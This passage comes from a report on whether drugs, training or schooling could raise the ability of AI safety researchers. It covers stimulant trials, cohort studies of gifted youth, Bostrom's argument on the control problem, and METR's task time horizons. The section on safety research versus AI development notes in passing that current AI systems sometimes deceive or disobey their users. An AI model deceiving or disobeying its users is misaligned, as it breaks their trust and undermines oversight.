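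None of these averages measures performance at work, and Roberts and colleagues call it speculative whether better scores would lead to better results in a job or a degree. Their data also cover only the first day of use, so they cannot show the effects of taking a stimulant every working day for a year.

### More effort, worse moves

Two kinds of trial resemble demanding work more closely. One tested stimulants in chess players and belongs with the other evidence from chess. The other used a puzzle in which people search methodically for the best of many possible answers. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 adults aged 18 to 35 all three drugs and a placebo, in four sessions at least a week apart. Neither volunteers nor staff knew which capsule was which.

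Ninety minutes after taking the capsule, each volunteer began a set of "knapsack" problems. Each problem showed 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, and the volunteer had up to four minutes to find the most valuable set within a weight limit. With 12 items there are 4,096 possible sets. The obvious method is to take the items with the most value per unit of weight until nothing else fits, but it often fails. Suppose the limit is 10, one item weighs 6 and is worth 9, and two others weigh 5 and are worth 7 each. This method selects only the first item, for a total of 9, because neither of the others then fits, but the best answer is the other two, which are worth 14 together.

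The volunteers found the best answer about half the time, and the drugs made no clear difference to how often they did. But the drugs changed how people worked. On methylphenidate, volunteers spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem and moved items in or out of the knapsack six more times. They spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they had on the hardest ones after a placebo. Dextroamphetamine had a similar effect, and modafinil had a weaker one that could be due to chance.

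Despite the extra effort, the value of the final knapsack fell slightly. The drop seems tiny, about 0.3 percent if the reported coefficient of −0.003 is a fraction of the best possible value, as in the team's charts. The value gained per move fell much more clearly, by about as much as if the problems had been one and a half steps harder on the team's difficulty scale of 0 to 4.

Part of that fall is arithmetic, because people who make more moves and finish with the same value gain less value per move. But Bowman and colleagues also looked at each person's first full knapsack, before the extra moves could affect the count, and it shared fewer items with the best answer when the person had taken a drug. The volunteers seem to have started less systematically and then tried harder to recover.

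The trial gives reason to doubt that a drug's effect on simple tests predicts its effect on complicated work. The same volunteers took four standard tests of reaction time, planning, spatial memory and self-control. Neither their scores nor the drugs' effects on those scores predicted how the drugs would affect them on the knapsack problems. However, a 2015 review of modafinil by Battleday and Brem found that the benefits were more reliable on complex tasks than on simple ones. One trial with 40 people does not overturn that finding, but the complex tasks in ordinary drug studies are much simpler than a knapsack problem, let alone an audit of an AI system.

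### Why people who start high may gain less

In the knapsack trial, people who got more value than average from each move on placebo tended to fall below average on a drug, and vice versa. The trial's average hides this pattern. The correlation between a person's standing on placebo and on the drug was −0.43 for methylphenidate, −0.55 for modafinil and −0.21 for dextroamphetamine.

If this is right, the drugs are a poor choice for AI safety researchers, who are presumably well above average at methodical searching. Luck could explain some of the reversal, because people who happen to do well in one session usually do worse in the next, whatever they have taken, but this would only pull them back towards the average, not past it. A better reason for doubt is the odd pattern in individual responses. People's responses to modafinil and dextroamphetamine matched closely, while their responses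 to methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine ran in opposite directions, though these are the two drugs that act most alike. The figures are also a statistical model's estimates for each person, not raw scores. Somebody needs to repeat the trial before anyone relies on the reversal.

There is at least a plausible mechanism by which the same dose of a stimulant could help some people and impair others. Stimulants raise the activity of dopamine and norepinephrine, two chemicals that carry signals between brain cells. Performance may follow an inverted U, improving as their levels rise to some best level and then getting worse. If the best level is 10 on an arbitrary scale, a dose that adds 4 would help a person who starts at 5, by moving them to 9, but impair a person who starts at 9, by moving them to 13. This fits the clearer benefits in people with ADHD, whose levels are consistently low, and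 Roberts and colleagues suggest that differences in starting level may be one reason the average effects are so small.

However, the theory places people on the curve by brain chemistry, not talent, and nobody has shown that gifted people are generally near the top. The best level may also differ between abilities, so a dose that steadies attention could be too much for flexible planning.

Some of the pattern comes from the tests. A person who already gets 19 out of 20 questions right can get only one more right, even if the drug helps, whereas real research has no such ceiling.

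The 2010 review found that modafinil improved wakefulness, memory and executive function more in people who had gone without sleep than in rested people. An exhausted engineer on a night shift might get more out of it than the table suggests, but most of the gain would be recovery of what she had lost by not sleeping. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, an essay on what chess can teach policymakers about such drugs, describes a "stark discrepancy" between what people expect of them and what they do.

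### Working-memory training and the problem of transfer

Working memory holds information in mind while a person uses it, such as when multiplying 17 by 6 without paper. People with good working memory also tend to reason well about unfamiliar problems, an ability called fluid intelligence. This suggested that training working memory might be a cheap way to raise intelligence. In a typical exercise, the trainee watches a stream of letters and presses a key whenever the current letter matches the one three places back. The program makes the task harder as the trainee improves.

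Nearly everyone gets better at the exercise, but the important result is transfer, which is improvement on tasks the person has not practised. *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?* (2025), on brain training in healthy older people, makes the usual distinction between near and far transfer. Near transfer is improvement on similar tasks, such as a different test of working memory. Far transfer is improvement on tasks with little resemblance to the exercise, such as understanding a difficult text. An overseer needs far transfer because the job does not involve exercises such as matching letters.

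Gains from working memory training shrink quickly as tests become less like the practised exercises. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* summarises a meta-analysis of 87 studies that compared trained groups with control groups that did some other activity. Trained people scored about 0.8 SD higher (12 points on an IQ scale) on the exercises they had practised or very similar ones, and about 0.3 SD higher (4 or 5 points) on other tests of working memory. They scored less than 0.1 SD higher (at most 1 or 2 points) on tests of verbal and nonverbal ability, reading comprehension and arithmetic.

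Some researchers do think that far transfer happens. *Are training and transfer effects of working memory updating training modulated by achievement motivation?* cites Au and colleagues as an example. Their 2015 meta-analysis put the gain in fluid intelligence at about a quarter of an SD, or 3 to 4 IQ points. Much of the dispute is about control groups. If the control group does nothing, the trained group may do better because its members expect to, or because they have got used to sitting at a screen and concentrating.

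*Working memory training in healthy young adults* reports a trial that used both kinds of control. Researchers randomly assigned adults aged 18 to 40 to six weeks of online memory training, six weeks of processing-speed exercises, or no training. Several scores rose between the first and last tests, but by similar amounts in all the groups, as happens when people take the same test twice. The memory trainees showed neither near nor far transfer. Without control groups, the researchers could easily have reported that the training raised intelligence.

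Later work has mostly found limited benefits too. *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults* (2024) combined six earlier meta-analyses of randomised trials, which covered memory exercises, mindfulness, physical activity and video games. The training slightly improved working memory, and no method was demonstrably better than the others. *Limited training and transfer effects in older and young adults* (2024) found that twelve sessions led to limited gains on the trained tasks and limited transfer to other tasks. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer of General Perceptual or Cognitive Training to Sports Performance* (2024) found no evidence that such training helps athletes perform better in their sport.

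A defender of training can reply that the dose was too small. Many programs total ten or twelve hours, which is little time to change a trait as stable as intelligence. Padulo, Cascone and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive and Psychological Transfer Effects of Length-Dependent Working Memory Training*, compared three one-hour sessions with eighteen in healthy older adults and found that the gains closest to the exercise seemed to grow with the number of sessions. But if the training does not transfer, more of it could simply make people very good at the exercise.

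### Training a specific kind of judgement

Training works better when it teaches the job itself. The best-known example is the Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues ran from 2011 to 2015 as an entry in forecasting tournaments funded by the American intelligence community. Thousands of volunteers, nearly all university graduates, estimated the probability of political and economic events, such as a head of government leaving office before a given date. The organisers randomly assigned some volunteers to a short course and others to none.

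The course took less than an hour. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened in the past, average several estimates, revise their forecasts as news came in, and watch for common errors such as overconfidence.

The organisers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it happens, the score is

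(1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18

Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers "fifty-fifty" gets 0.5. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, reported that trained forecasters scored 6 to 11 percent better than untrained ones in each of the four years. That is a modest improvement. A forecaster who always gave 61% to the outcome that came true would score about 0.30, and always giving it 63% instead would improve that score by about 10 percent.

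Two percentage points is a useful gain from a one-hour course, which the volunteers applied to real events over the following months. The memory trainees spent ten hours or more and gained almost nothing outside their exercises. The forecasters did not need far transfer, because the course taught methods they could apply directly to their questions. Cognitive ability and practice also improved accuracy, largely independently of the training.

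The result does not show that the forecasters improved at anything else, and a percentage change in the Brier score cannot be converted into IQ points. An AI overseer might use the same habits to estimate how likely a piece of code is to contain a fault and to decide which pieces to examine closely, but the tournaments did not test this. They do suggest that an organisation with an hour to train its reviewers should teach them about the faults they will meet before trying to raise their general ability.

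### What a year of schooling adds

People who stay in education longer score higher on intelligence tests, but that is partly because clever children stay longer. Researchers can't randomly keep children out of school, so they look for situations that come close to an experiment. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 142 estimates from 28 studies, which used three methods to separate the effect of schooling from that of already being clever.

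Seven of the studies tested people in childhood and again much later, on average 53 years later. They compared people who had the same childhood score but different amounts of education:

later score = a + b × (years of education) + c × (childhood score)

Here b is the gain per year, and the average across these studies was 1.2 IQ points.

Another eleven studies used changes in the law. In the 1960s Norway added two years to compulsory schooling, but different municipalities made the change at different times, so boys of nearly the same age had to stay in school for different lengths of time depending on where they lived. Nearly all of them later took an intelligence test for military service. The calculation in such studies is essentially

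gain per year = (change in average score) / (change in average years of schooling)

If a reform makes one pupil in five stay for an extra year, average schooling rises by 0.2 years. If the average score of the whole age group then rises by 0.4 points, the pupils whom the reform kept in school account for the entire rise, and their gain is 0.4 / 0.2, or 2 points per extra year. The Norwegian estimate was 3.7 points per year, and the average over all the reforms was 2.1.

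The remaining ten studies compared children born just before the cutoff date for starting school with children born just after it. The two groups are almost the same age, but the older one has had an extra year of lessons. This comparison gave the largest gain, 5.2 points. The gain was larger on tests of material that schools teach, such as arithmetic and reading (6.2 points), than on other tests (3.8). The children were about ten years old, and no study had checked whether their lead lasted into adulthood.

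The 2.1 points from the reforms are probably the best guide to a lasting gain, because people in those studies took their tests at an average age of 48 and the benefit was no smaller in older groups than in younger ones. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* used DNA variants associated with longer schooling as a natural experiment and found a similar gain of 0.16 SD per extra year, or 2.4 IQ points (0.16 × 15). That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because these variants also tend to be more common in people from better-off homes, the same problem that inflates polygenic scores among unrelated people.

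A school year contains roughly 900 hours of lessons. Based on the numbers above, if an hour of memory training raised IQ as much as an hour of school, ten hours would add about 0.02 of an IQ point.

It is less clear what the extra points consist of. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) reports on 1,091 Scots who took ten different tests at about 70, most of whom had also taken an intelligence test at 11. If schooling had raised general ability, people with more of it should have done better on all ten tests, especially those that best reflect general ability. The data better fitted a model in which education directly improved scores on seven of the tests and had no effect on general ability. The strongest link was with remembering a story. Three tests of holding and rearranging numbers, letters or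 positions in memory showed no separate benefit. The study was observational and had a single childhood test as its baseline, so it isn't conclusive, but it suggests that schooling may also have a transfer problem.

We don't know whether the IQ points people gain from education improve their job performance, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no study that had tested this. Education helps people do many jobs, but that doesn't show that the IQ gains help, because an engineer who has learned to build bridges would be more useful even if her IQ had not changed.

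### People who already have doctorates

The results of the reforms describe only people like the teenagers they affected, who would otherwise have left school as early as the law allowed, so the 2.1 points should not be multiplied by the number of years an AI researcher might spend on further study. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, a 2020 review, lists reasons to expect less from later years: learning may level off, older students' brains may adapt less easily, and people with a lot of education would probably be doing mentally demanding work if they were not studying. In that last case, the extra year replaces something that was already good for them, such as a year of research for someone with a doctorate.

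The 1.2 points from the studies with a childhood test is the closest estimate of the effect of university, but it is probably too high because the childhood test measures ability imperfectly. If two children both score 110 at the age of ten, but one is slightly abler and had a bad day, that child is more likely to go to university and more likely to do well on a test at 34. The equation attributes the whole difference in their later scores to university.

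Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, corrected for this in data on 6,766 British people born in 1970. They estimated from earlier research that a test score at age ten correlates at about 0.84 with true ability at the start of higher education. They also allowed for the crude scoring of the adult test, which had only 23 questions. The usual method gave 0.86 IQ points per year of higher education, and the corrected one gave 0.42. The corrected result is sensitive to the assumed correlation, and would be 0.32 with a correlation of 0.82 and 0.51 with a correlation of 0.86. Another weakness is that the adult test measured numeracy, not general intelligence.

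Most of the gain seems to come early. People with two years of education after 16 did better than a constant gain per year would predict. To see what could produce this result, Eriksson and colleagues simulated total gains of 2.4 points after two years, 3.1 after six and 3.8 after ten. The simulation gave the same average estimate as a constant gain would, and a similar surplus at two years. In the simulation, the last four years add about 0.7 points, or less than 0.2 a year.

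Even this is weak evidence about doctorates, because the most educated group in the British data had only 426 people and combined doctorates with master's degrees and a one-year teaching certificate. A better test would assign higher education by lottery, and the United States came close to doing so during the Vietnam War. It drafted young men by randomly drawn birth dates, and those who served could later go to college at public expense. *Impact of Vietnam-era G.I. Bill eligibility on the distribution of later-life memory scores*, from 2026, used the lottery to estimate the effect of eligibility on men's memory in later life. Eligibility may have raised their scores a little and also made the scores decline faster, but the estimates were too uncertain for a firm conclusion. A low draft number also sent men to war, which could have affected their memories in other ways.

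Studying can still be worthwhile for an AI safety researcher. A cryptographer who spends a year learning how neural networks work may become far more useful to a safety team without any gain in IQ. But she gains knowledge of one subject, and the figures for schoolchildren cannot measure the value of that knowledge.

### Why the gains do not add up

Methylphenidate is worth about 3 points and a year of schooling about 2, but nobody has measured a combined gain of five points, the figure the question began with. The drug's effect was found in rested volunteers in their twenties and lasts a few hours after a dose, while the schooling effect was found in people whom a law kept in school at about 15 and lasts for decades. A researcher with a doctorate already has whatever gain school could give her, and the drug might lower her score if the reversal in the knapsack trial is real.

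The points also measure different things. Methylphenidate improved recall by 0.43 SD, which converts to more than 6 IQ-scale points, but recall is only a small part of an IQ test. Suppose a test has ten equally weighted parts, each with an SD of 1, and any two of them correlate at 0.4. The SD of the total is then

√(10 + 10 × 9 × 0.4) = 6.8

A gain of 0.43 on one part raises the total by 0.43 / 6.8, or 0.06 SD, which is about 1 IQ point. If schooling has already improved a person's memory for stories, as it seems to have done for the Scots, a drug that acts on recall might add to that improvement or overlap with it. To find out, researchers would have to give the drug to people with different amounts of schooling and compare the gains.

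## Cohort studies: what more able people would contribute

Trials and genetic calculations estimate gains in test points, but neither shows how much those gains would improve research. The closest evidence comes from cohort studies, which follow people from an early test into their careers. Two of these studies followed people already near the top of the human range, so they are a better guide to AI researchers than studies of the general population.

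### Differences within the top 1 percent

The psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, with a plan to follow its participants for 50 years. Pupils of about 12 or 13 who scored in the top few percent on the standardised tests their American schools already gave could enter a talent search, where they took the SAT, an admissions exam for university applicants (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001). The study recruited more than 6,000 people in five cohorts.

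Very able and extraordinary children would all get nearly full marks on a test for their own age, but an exam meant for 17-year-olds separates them. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reports that a mathematics score of 500 out of 800 by age 13 placed a child in the top 1 in 200, and a score of 700 in the top 1 in 10,000.

Lubinski and Benbow divided more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1 percent of ability, into four groups by their combined mathematical and verbal scores. More than 25 years later, the top group was more likely than the bottom group to have earned a doctorate, published a scientific or literary work, secured a patent or reached the top 5 percent of incomes. Even the bottom group did far better than the general population, in which fewer than 2 percent earn a doctorate and about 1 percent hold a patent. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that there is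 no threshold beyond which more ability stops mattering.

However, the groups differed by more than five IQ points. If the participants' IQs were distributed like the top 1 percent of a normal curve, the bottom quarter would average about 136 and the top quarter about 147.

Medical Xpress (2007) reports that 50 percent of those who had scored above 700 on the SAT held a doctorate by age 33, compared with 30 percent of those who had scored closer to 500. The cutoffs for those scores are about 17 points apart on an IQ-like scale, so a five-point difference would correspond to roughly six more doctorates per hundred people. This conversion is crude because it treats a mathematics score as an IQ and assumes that the doctorate rate rises linearly between the groups.

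The pattern extends beyond earning doctorates to producing research. In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, Park and colleagues followed 1,586 of the participants and compared those whose highest degrees were at the same level. Among holders of bachelor's degrees, master's degrees and doctorates, those with higher mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. Longer education therefore cannot fully explain why high scorers produce more.

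Many of the most able people never go into research. Lubinski and Benbow report on 320 participants who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning, and on 259 similar people identified by Duke University. In the first group, 44 percent earned doctorates, 15 percent secured patents, and 7.5 percent got tenure at a research-intensive university. In the second, the figures were 37, 9 and 4.3 percent. Others in the two groups include a professional poker player and a lawyer who has argued more than ten cases before the US Supreme Court. An enhancement that produced a hundred more people this able might add fewer than ten tenured researchers.

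A single score also misses some of the relevant ability. Among 563 participants who also took spatial reasoning tests, those who later secured patents tended to be stronger in spatial than in verbal ability. Both embryo-screening companies checked their predictions against a British test that covers only verbal and numerical reasoning, so those checks don't show how much selection would add to spatial ability.

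### Olympiad scores and later mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for high-school students. Each country enters up to six people, who attempt six problems worth seven points each, for a maximum of 42. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced all 4,710 people who last competed between 1981 and 2000. It used mathematical databases to find their doctorates, publications and citations, and checked who had won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, or spoken at the International Congress of Mathematicians, an honour in the field.

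They then estimated how much each outcome rose with the Olympiad score, after allowing for country and year. The average score was 16 and the SD was 11. The last column below extends their estimates from one point to one SD.

| Outcome | Share of all participants | One more point | One SD more (11 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | 22% | +1 percentage point | +11 percentage points |
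| Publications | – | +2.6% | +33% |
| Citations | – | +4.3% | +59% |
| Congress speaker | 1% | +0.1 percentage points | +1.1 percentage points |
| Fields Medal | 0.2% | +0.03 percentage points | +0.3 percentage points |

Points on the harder problems predicted later success better than points on the easier ones. The differences were largest for the rarest achievements. An Olympiad gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a doctorate from one of the world's top ten mathematics departments. That ratio depends on very few people (0.2 percent of 4,710 is about nine), but the more numerous congress speakers show the same pattern.

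Nobody can convert an Olympiad point into IQ points. A participant might gain ten points by practising old problems for a year, and Agarwal and Gaule take no position on how much of the score reflects innate ability rather than practice.

They also found that circumstances matter about as much as the score. Participants from low-income countries produced 34 percent fewer publications and received 56 percent fewer citations than participants from high-income countries with the same score. In their equations, that disadvantage equals the effect of scoring about 12 points lower, which is more than one SD. If everyone had produced as much as participants from high-income countries with the same score, the group would have published about 10 percent more papers and received 17 percent more citations, without anybody becoming more able. Some of the gap may have other causes, for example if participants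 from low-income countries train harder for the Olympiad or enter it mainly to get into a good university.

### Why these differences do not measure the effect of enhancement

Both studies compare different people, while enhancement would change one person. An able teenager often also has educated parents, good schools and an interest in the subject, and a drug would supply none of these. If *b* is what one extra point of ability does for a person's output, the difference that a cohort study observes per point is

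observed difference = b + c × d

where *c* is the effect of some other advantage, and *d* is how much more common that advantage becomes with each extra point. Suppose that a point of ability adds 0.2 papers to a career, that studying at a top department adds 10 papers, and that each point goes with a 3 percent higher chance of having studied at one. The study will find 0.2 + 10 × 0.03, or 0.5 papers per point. A researcher who gains five points from a drug at the age of 35 has already finished her studies, so she will write one more paper, not the two and a half that the study suggests.

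A child born after embryo selection could do better than that, because her ability might win her a place at the top department. But if the department has a fixed number of places, she displaces somebody else, who then writes fewer papers. Science as a whole would therefore gain less than her own career would show.

High scores can also bring opportunities directly. Lubinski and Benbow think precocious children are more likely to have outstanding careers if they get enough of the right kind of schooling. Children who do well in a talent search are more likely to be offered that schooling. An Olympiad medal may also impress an admissions committee.

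Luck causes an error in the other direction. It affects scores based on six problems or a single morning's exam, which weakens the measured relationship between those scores and later work. A real gain in ability could therefore be worth more than the same difference in test scores. The cohort studies make it plausible that a few points would improve research within the human range, but they cannot show by how much, because nobody knows the size of either error.

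### One percent of ten million scientists

Even a tiny effect on each person might matter if enough people benefited. The argument goes back at least to a talk for the Nature Podcast on 31 January 2008 by Bostrom (2008), in *Three Ways to Advance Science*. He imagined a cheap, safe drug that improved all-round mental performance by 1 percent. No individual would notice much difference, but if all of the world's 10 million scientists took it, he argued, science would speed up by roughly as much as if it had gained 100,000 scientists:

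10,000,000 × 1% = 100,000

Bostrom added that even Einstein or Darwin at his peak could not have contributed that much in a year. The version of the talk reprinted in 80,000 Hours' *3 Ways to Advance Science* (2012) has "at least the same amount" instead of "roughly the same amount", and includes a remark that the true effect is probably much greater.

The multiplication works only if performing 1 percent better means producing 1 percent more science. That isn't guaranteed, because IQ scores only rank people, so "1 percent better" has no fixed meaning on that scale. In the knapsack trial, stimulants made people work harder but produce slightly worse answers. But the Olympiad results suggest that small differences in ability can go with large differences in output.

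It also requires that scientists' output adds up, which it may not if they duplicate one another's work. Suppose progress grows with the square root of the number of scientists, but in direct proportion to how well each one performs. Adding 1 percent more scientists then speeds up progress by only 0.5 percent, so matching the drug would take 200,000 extra scientists, and the stronger wording in the reprint would be right. New scientists also need jobs. Agarwal and Gaule cite Borjas and Doran's finding that the Russian mathematicians who came to the United States after the Soviet collapse displaced some American ones. The drug would not have this problem, since it improves people who already have posts.

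But better scientists may duplicate one another's work too, by reaching the same discoveries slightly sooner. In that case a 1 percent improvement is still equivalent to 100,000 extra scientists, but each would increase progress by only 0.5 percent.

Problems can also get harder as a field advances. *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) discusses work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on computer chips. Since 1971, the number of transistors on a chip had grown by about 35 percent a year, but the number of researchers had grown eighteenfold. To keep up that pace, the field needed about 6 percent more researchers every year. A drug that made all of them 1 percent more productive would have replaced about two months of that growth, and a drug that made them 10 percent more productive would have replaced about a year and a half. These gains are real, but much smaller than the figure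 of 100,000 scientists suggests.

The figure of 100,000 also depends on the 10 million. In a field of 1,000 AI safety researchers, the same 1 percent is worth ten people, and hiring ten people would probably be easier than developing a drug.

Enhancement would have a bigger advantage over hiring if only the most able researchers can solve some safety problems. Suppose the 1,000 researchers have an average IQ of 130 with an SD of 10, and solving a particular problem takes an IQ of at least 155. About 6 of them could solve it. If everyone gained five points, about 23 could. Getting to 23 by hiring from the same pool would take about 2,700 more researchers. These numbers are invented, and real problems rarely have such a sharp cutoff. In the precocious-youth study, for example, success became steadily more common as scores rose. Still, a simple sum can undervalue a small gain when progress depends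 on a few exceptional people.

### Would safety research gain more than AI development?

A drug that helped all scientists would also help those who build AI. Bostrom discussed this problem in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on the dangers of AI far more capable than people. He calls the task of keeping such a system from causing harm the control problem. According to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's reasoning, cognitive enhancement is risky because more able people might reach superintelligence sooner, but it could also reduce the risk by helping them solve the control problem.

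Bostrom thinks the benefit may well be larger, because the control problem may depend more on insight and foresight than AI development does. Developers can improve a system by trial and error, and faster computers help them even when they have no new ideas. The people who must control a superintelligent system may not get a second attempt, so they need to foresee how it could go wrong.

*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), a blog post by someone who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), develops the same idea. Developers can learn from an AI that fails harmlessly and try again, but not if the first sufficiently powerful system kills everyone. Safety therefore requires understanding the system in theory before building it, and the post concludes that more brainpower would improve the chances of a good outcome more than it would increase the ability to cause a bad one.

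This argument is weaker if safety researchers can learn from failures too. They can experiment on today's systems, which sometimes deceive or disobey their users without destroying anything. If the methods that work on these systems also work on much more capable ones, safety research is largely trial and error, and insight has no special importance in it. Bostrom's point still holds if the methods fail without warning at some higher level of capability.

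The main objection is that much of the world's talent already goes into building AI. An entry on *differential intellectual progress* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, adds that unsafe AI needs only advances in capability, while safe AI also needs a theory of safety. Most research aims at capability, so general progress mostly brings unsafe AI closer.

*HIA and X-risk part 1* accepts that many enhanced people might go into AI development, but replies that more able developers would see the danger sooner and find it harder to dismiss warnings from people obviously cleverer than themselves. The post offers no data for this, and concedes that very intelligent people can talk themselves into false beliefs. It also borrows a "reversal test" from Bostrom's work, arguing that if making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk, and today's level is unlikely to be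 exactly the best one, then making people more intelligent probably would reduce it. A critic who thinks that talent mainly speeds up AI development would not accept the first premise, since less intelligent people would take longer to build dangerous AI. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, by the same author, collects arguments for the opposite conclusion.

Some supporters have a much larger change in mind. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls modest enhancement "a net-positive technology" but also discusses a team of "genetically engineered supergeniuses". Whether such people could grow up in time depends on when superhuman AI arrives, which the forecasts try to estimate.

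Suppose that at the present pace developers will build superhuman AI in 10 years, and that researchers will need 12 years to make it safe. If enhancement speeds up both groups by 10 percent, the AI arrives after 9.1 years and the safety methods after 10.9. The AI still comes first, and governments have almost a year less to prepare. For the safety methods to come first, safety research would have to speed up by over 20 percent more than AI development.

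If safety research is only four months behind, a much smaller advantage is enough. Suppose enhancement makes safety researchers 10 percent faster and AI developers 5 percent faster. The safety methods would then be ready after 9.4 years, about seven weeks before the AI. A moderate enhancement could therefore decide a close race, but only if it helps safety research more than AI development.

An organisation could also deliberately give safety researchers the advantage through what it teaches its own staff, whereas it could not easily keep a general-purpose drug away from AI developers. A course on finding hidden faults in AI systems would probably help safety more than capability, just as the one-hour forecasting course improved people's forecasting.

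According to the summary in *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom's book also suggests that people may control AI more easily if the gap in ability is smaller. Enhancement would then help overseers even if it sped up both kinds of research equally.

### Evidence that would decide between them

Researchers could test whether ability matters more in safety research than in AI development by following people with known early scores into both fields. If output rises more steeply with the score in safety research, Bostrom is probably right about insight. Output is hard to measure, however, because a much-cited safety paper may not make any system safer. A better measure might be how many deliberately planted faults a researcher's methods find. For comparison, experimenters could give the same people a capability task, such as making a small model more accurate.

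Career records would show where the extra talent would go. Agarwal and Gaule looked up the current jobs of 2,272 Olympiad medallists, but sorted them only into mathematics departments, other university departments and industry. A follow-up could count how many later contestants joined AI companies, how many of those work on safety, and whether the proportion working on safety changes with Olympiad score. If the highest scorers mostly build more capable systems, adding more people like them would probably speed up AI development more than safety research, unless each person who works on safety makes a much larger difference.

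An AI company could also test what limits each field by giving some teams more computing power and others more senior researchers, then comparing their progress. If capability teams benefit mostly from extra computing power and safety teams mostly from extra senior researchers, enhancement would favour safety even if the two fields attracted equally able researchers.

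## Measurements of AI: how fast systems cross the human range

Gaining a few IQ points can help people keep up with AI only while machines are near the human level, so it matters how long machines stay there. Researchers cannot determine this from IQ scores, so they choose one task, measure how well beginners and champions do it, and record when machines reached each level.

### From beginner to champion

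AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the future of AI, reconstructed this history for several tasks.

| Task | Human levels at the start and end | Time machines took |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any human | About 50 years |
| English draughts | Beginner to better than any human | Over 30 years |
| Go | Beginner to better than any human | Over 30 years (from before 1987 to 2017) |
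| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet, a collection of photographs to label | Untrained to trained human | 3 years (about 2012 to 2015) |

Part of the variation comes from how far apart the beginner and expert levels are. On ImageNet, a program names five categories for each photograph and scores if one of them is right. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), programs needed over 14 years to match an untrained person, but only three more to match a trained one. The second step is short because an untrained person can already tell a dog from a bus, and training mostly teaches her the breeds. A Go beginner has much more to learn. The human scale in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) runs from 30 kyu through the kyu and amateur dan grades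 to 9 professional dan.

How long AI takes to cross the human range also depends on when work on the task began. Programmers took up chess and draughts when computers were very slow, and much of their progress had to wait for faster ones. The people who worked on ImageNet already had fast processors, a huge set of labelled photographs and, from 2012, deep neural networks that could learn from them.

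Some tasks also suit machines better than others. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* began as an attempt to collect more crossing times but became mostly a comparison of what programs and people each do well, partly because researchers had tested some programs only against experts and so had no record of when those programs passed the average person.

Whether a system takes 3 years or 50 to cross the human range makes a large difference to how long an enhanced person could stay ahead of it. Suppose an enhancement moves someone a tenth of the way from the lower level to the upper one. At a steady pace, a chess program would need five years to make up the difference, a Go program at least three, and an image classifier less than four months.

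### METR's time horizon

Programming and research have no ladder of grades like Go's. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, instead measures their time horizons in human working time, usually at a 50% success rate. To estimate a model's horizon, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, its researchers:

1. collect more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can score;
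2. pay professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, and average the successful times;
3. run the AI model six times on each task and check suspicious successes for cheating;
4. fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task;
5. read off the length at which the curve passes 50%.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

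where t is the length of the task, h is the horizon, and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the Elo formula with tasks in place of opponents. As in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, which describes the method, the curve depends on the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty.

For example, METR first estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to METR figures posted on a forum in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those two horizons imply a k of about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 a 27 percent chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours. With that k, doubling the horizon raises a system's rating against the tasks by nearly 100 Elo points.

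A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster. METR's professionals come to each task without background knowledge, like a new hire, and so take longer than somebody who knows the project. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can replace an experienced employee for two hours. A model succeeds about half the time overall on tasks near its horizon, but its success rate varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

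In January 2026, METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, to about three and a half hours, although the model had not changed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released the next month, reached about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it gave only a lower bound of 16 hours and warned that higher values were unreliable with its current tasks.

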